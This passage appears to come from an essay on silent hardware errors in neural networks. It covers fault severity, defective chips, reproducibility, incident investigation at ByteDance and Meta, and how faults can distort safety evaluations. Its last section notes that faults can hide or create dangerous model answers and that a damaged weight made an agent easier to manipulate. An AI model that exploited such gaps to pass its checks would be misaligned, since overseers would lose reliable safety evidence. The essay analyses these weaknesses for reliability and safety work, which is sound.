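Critics can object that a network's own mistakes far outnumber those caused by hardware. A network that processes 30 images per second and mislabels 1 percent of them makes 1,080 mistakes an hour. Even at ConvNet's high rate of hardware-caused errors, particle strikes in the main buffer would cause one mistake every 11.4 million hours, or about one for every 12 billion the network makes on its own.

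Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* that errors caused by hardware faults differ in severity from a network's ordinary errors. A fault-free network tends to confuse similar things, such as a bus with a streetcar or a pickup truck, or a baby with a girl or a boy. In their tests, networks with an injected fault mistook a man for a mushroom and a baby for a snail.

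To measure the difference, the researchers sorted the labels by how a self-driving car should react. The first set covered people, vehicles, large animals and large structures, divided into groups. The second covered household objects, small animals and other things that rarely matter on the road. They counted a mistake as dangerous if an object from the first set received a label from the second set or from a different group within the first. Mistaking a flower for a boy didn't count, because it would only make the car too cautious.

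Researchers injected transient faults into 12 networks that classify ImageNet pictures and 13 that classify CIFAR-100 pictures. Of the label changes caused by these faults, 26 percent were dangerous on ImageNet and 37 percent on CIFAR-100. Those shares were 4.1 and 2.3 times as high as the shares among mistakes the networks made without faults.

The ImageNet result is about what random labels would produce. About 30 percent of the test pictures showed objects from the first set, and only mistakes on those pictures could be dangerous. If a fault replaced each label with a random one, nearly all the mistakes on those pictures would be dangerous, so dangerous mistakes would make up somewhat less than 30 percent of all mistakes. A fault-free network has a smaller share of dangerous mistakes because it has learned which things look alike.

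The comparison covers only cases where the label is already wrong or has changed. Without a fault, ResNet-50 got about 25 percent of pictures wrong. If about 6 percent of those errors were dangerous, as the averages imply, 1.6 percent of all pictures got a dangerous answer. A fault changed 1.7 percent of the answers, and if 26 percent of those changes were dangerous, it led to dangerous answers for 0.4 percent of pictures. So even when a fault is certain to occur, it adds less danger than the network's own mistakes. The fourfold difference in severity also barely offsets a ratio of 12 billion to one.

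I think the objection mostly holds for isolated particle strikes, but not for defective chips, because they repeat their errors. Suppose one chip in 1,000 is defective and gives a wrong answer to one request in 100. The fleet's error rate rises by only 0.001 percentage points, which is too little to notice in accuracy statistics. But if the network normally gets 1 percent of answers wrong, the owner of the defective chip sees about twice as many mistakes as everyone else.

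The assumed rate of one request in 100 is an illustration, since nobody knows the typical rate. The example's rate of defective devices is realistic, at least for data centres, where operators report about one in 1,000. The FIT estimates above do not include these defects.

ByteDance's 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours correspond to about 514 per billion hours. This is 51 times the target of 10 FIT (failures per billion hours), but the rates are not directly comparable because ByteDance counted detected corruptions in training jobs, and its GPUs were not automotive chips. Still, the comparison suggests that a safety case based only on particle strikes could miss the main source of corruption.

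Repeated errors can also defeat safeguards that assume unrelated mistakes in successive images, as the lasting phantom objects from stuck bits showed.

### Most flips do no harm

Networks masked most flips in the experiments, and the FIT rates above already account for this. AlexNet masked 99.84 percent of the flips in its main buffer, but the remaining 0.16 percent produced one failure in about 200 days across a million devices. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure.

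Masking also protects less well against a hardware defect than against a one-time bit flip, because each new image is another chance for the defect to change the answer. If a defect changes the answer for one image in 10,000, a neural network that processes 30 camera images per second will give a wrong answer about every five and a half minutes.

A persistent fault in the lowest mantissa bit of a weight will probably stay harmless however many images the network processes. It is more worrying when a fault has no effect on most inputs but causes serious errors on a few, because a short test on a device that seems healthy is likely to miss it.

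Meta similarly says that AI training is resilient to only a limited subset of silent corruptions, although people sometimes consider it self-resilient. Meta gives no numbers, and the training experiments on defective machines only partly support its claim, since just a few runs produced unusable models.

### Where silent errors matter little

Silent errors deserve little attention in many uses. If a photo-sorting app files a picture of a truck under birds, the user moves it or never notices. The model's ordinary mistakes will be far more common than those caused by hardware faults, and better training would help more than better hardware checks.

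Human review can also make silent errors tolerable if the reviewer can recognize a wrong answer. Someone checking picture labels will notice a truck labelled as a bird, but someone approving a hundred payments an hour may miss a wrong digit in one amount. Bit flips in language models can cause fluent mistakes, and a reviewer who only asks whether the text sounds plausible will miss most of them.

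Automatic checks can do better than people when a task has a clear standard of correctness. If a model writes a mathematical proof and a proof checker on another machine verifies it, a bit flip in the model can waste time, but the checker will still reject a false proof. Software tests offer weaker protection because they cover only some inputs.

Undetected errors give the most reason to distrust a system when a wrong answer can cause serious harm, the system acts before anyone can check the answer, and the same faulty device stays in service. A car's braking system meets all three conditions, as does an AI agent that makes payments without approval.

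### Reproducing a wrong answer

Even after someone notices a wrong answer, finding the cause may be impossible. Meta (2022) reports that silent errors leave no trace in system logs and can spread across several services. An investigator may therefore start with a service where the error did not originate.

The obvious way to check an answer for silent corruption is to run the request again. Language models' answers also vary on healthy hardware, so a different answer on the second run proves little. The blog post *When the Hardware Lies* (tianpan.co, 2026) points to this difficulty when it argues that checks for silent corruption ultimately rely on computing something twice and comparing the results exactly. That claim is too sweeping, since range checks don't repeat any computation.

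ByteDance removed this variation from its training jobs by fixing the random choices, the order of communication and the GPU routines. *SDCs in the Wild* reports that this had no measurable effect on training speed and cut debugging time by 70 percent. Doing the same in services that answer users may slow them down more, as the slower routines from Thinking Machines showed.

An operator that can't make its service reproducible can still record which machine produced each answer. If 1,000 machines share the work equally, the chance that three random complaints would all trace to the same machine is one in a million. When three unrelated complaints trace to one machine, it is worth testing even if nobody can reproduce the answers. A software bug that affects all machines would lead to complaints about answers from many of them.

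### Investigating an incident

In one case at ByteDance, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the next two. It spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, each time at a different step from before. Anyone who had looked only at the third and fourth runs would have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

An error message can also point to the wrong place. In another case, a GPU miscalculated while preparing data for a mixture-of-experts model, and the program crashed several lines later with a message about mismatched data sizes. The code there was correct, but the message made the failure look like a software bug. According to *SDCs in the Wild*, engineers often spend days or weeks on such failures and consider the hardware only after ruling out everything else.

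This order makes sense when hardware faults are rare, but it leaves the faulty GPU in service for longer. Replaying the job can also take a lot of computation. If a defect visibly changes the loss in only one step in 10,000, finding it with the usual software method would, by the study's estimate, take nearly three times as much computation as the whole training run. ByteDance's replay system takes less than an hour to confirm that a suspected GPU is faulty.

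A restart can hide the evidence of a hardware defect. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that a diagnostic tool had flagged for a memory fault. After a reboot, the GPU passed every offline test, but a month later it corrupted data again and the tool reported the same fault. Operators normally restart a machine after a crash, so they could easily restart a defective GPU several times, believing each time that they had fixed it.

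A software bug can also be mistaken for a hardware fault. ByteDance's detection system once raised an alarm because the training software had read invalid data and written outside its assigned memory. The recomputed result didn't match the original, just as with a hardware fault, but replacing the GPU wouldn't have fixed the bug.

To find out why a deployed system gave a wrong answer, an investigator needs the original input, the model version, the software settings, and access to the original machine before anyone restarts it. Few users of an online service could obtain any of these.

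### Safety evaluations on faulty machines

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it gives dangerous advice, follows hidden instructions or behaves badly in other ways. These evaluations rest on the same assumption as accuracy tests. There seems to be no published case of a hardware fault changing an evaluation's outcome, so the following concern is an inference from other evidence.

The closest evidence comes from eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined. All had passed strict stress tests, and ByteDance had certified them as healthy before they corrupted training jobs. A developer that runs evaluations on similarly certified machines can't be sure they all compute correctly.

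A fault would usually have little effect on an average score. If it changes 1 percent of the answers, accuracy can shift by at most one percentage point. A fault can distort the results more when an evaluation looks for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to two of 1,000 prompts. A fault that changes ten answers at random would probably leave both dangerous ones in place, but if it removed them, the model would look safe. The fault could also add a dangerous answer that the model would never give without it.

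A fault that appears after the evaluation worries me more, because a developer may evaluate a model on a few machines and then run it on thousands. For example, the damaged weight in Rubey and colleagues' agent made it easier to manipulate. Neither an evaluation on healthy hardware nor a routine accuracy check on the damaged machine could have revealed this damage.

Developers can reduce the first problem by running part of the evaluation on different machines under reproducible settings and investigating every difference in the results. They could address the second by rerunning a small set of safety prompts on the machines that serve users. Both methods would mainly catch faults that affect many answers. A set of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss a defect that changes one answer in a million.
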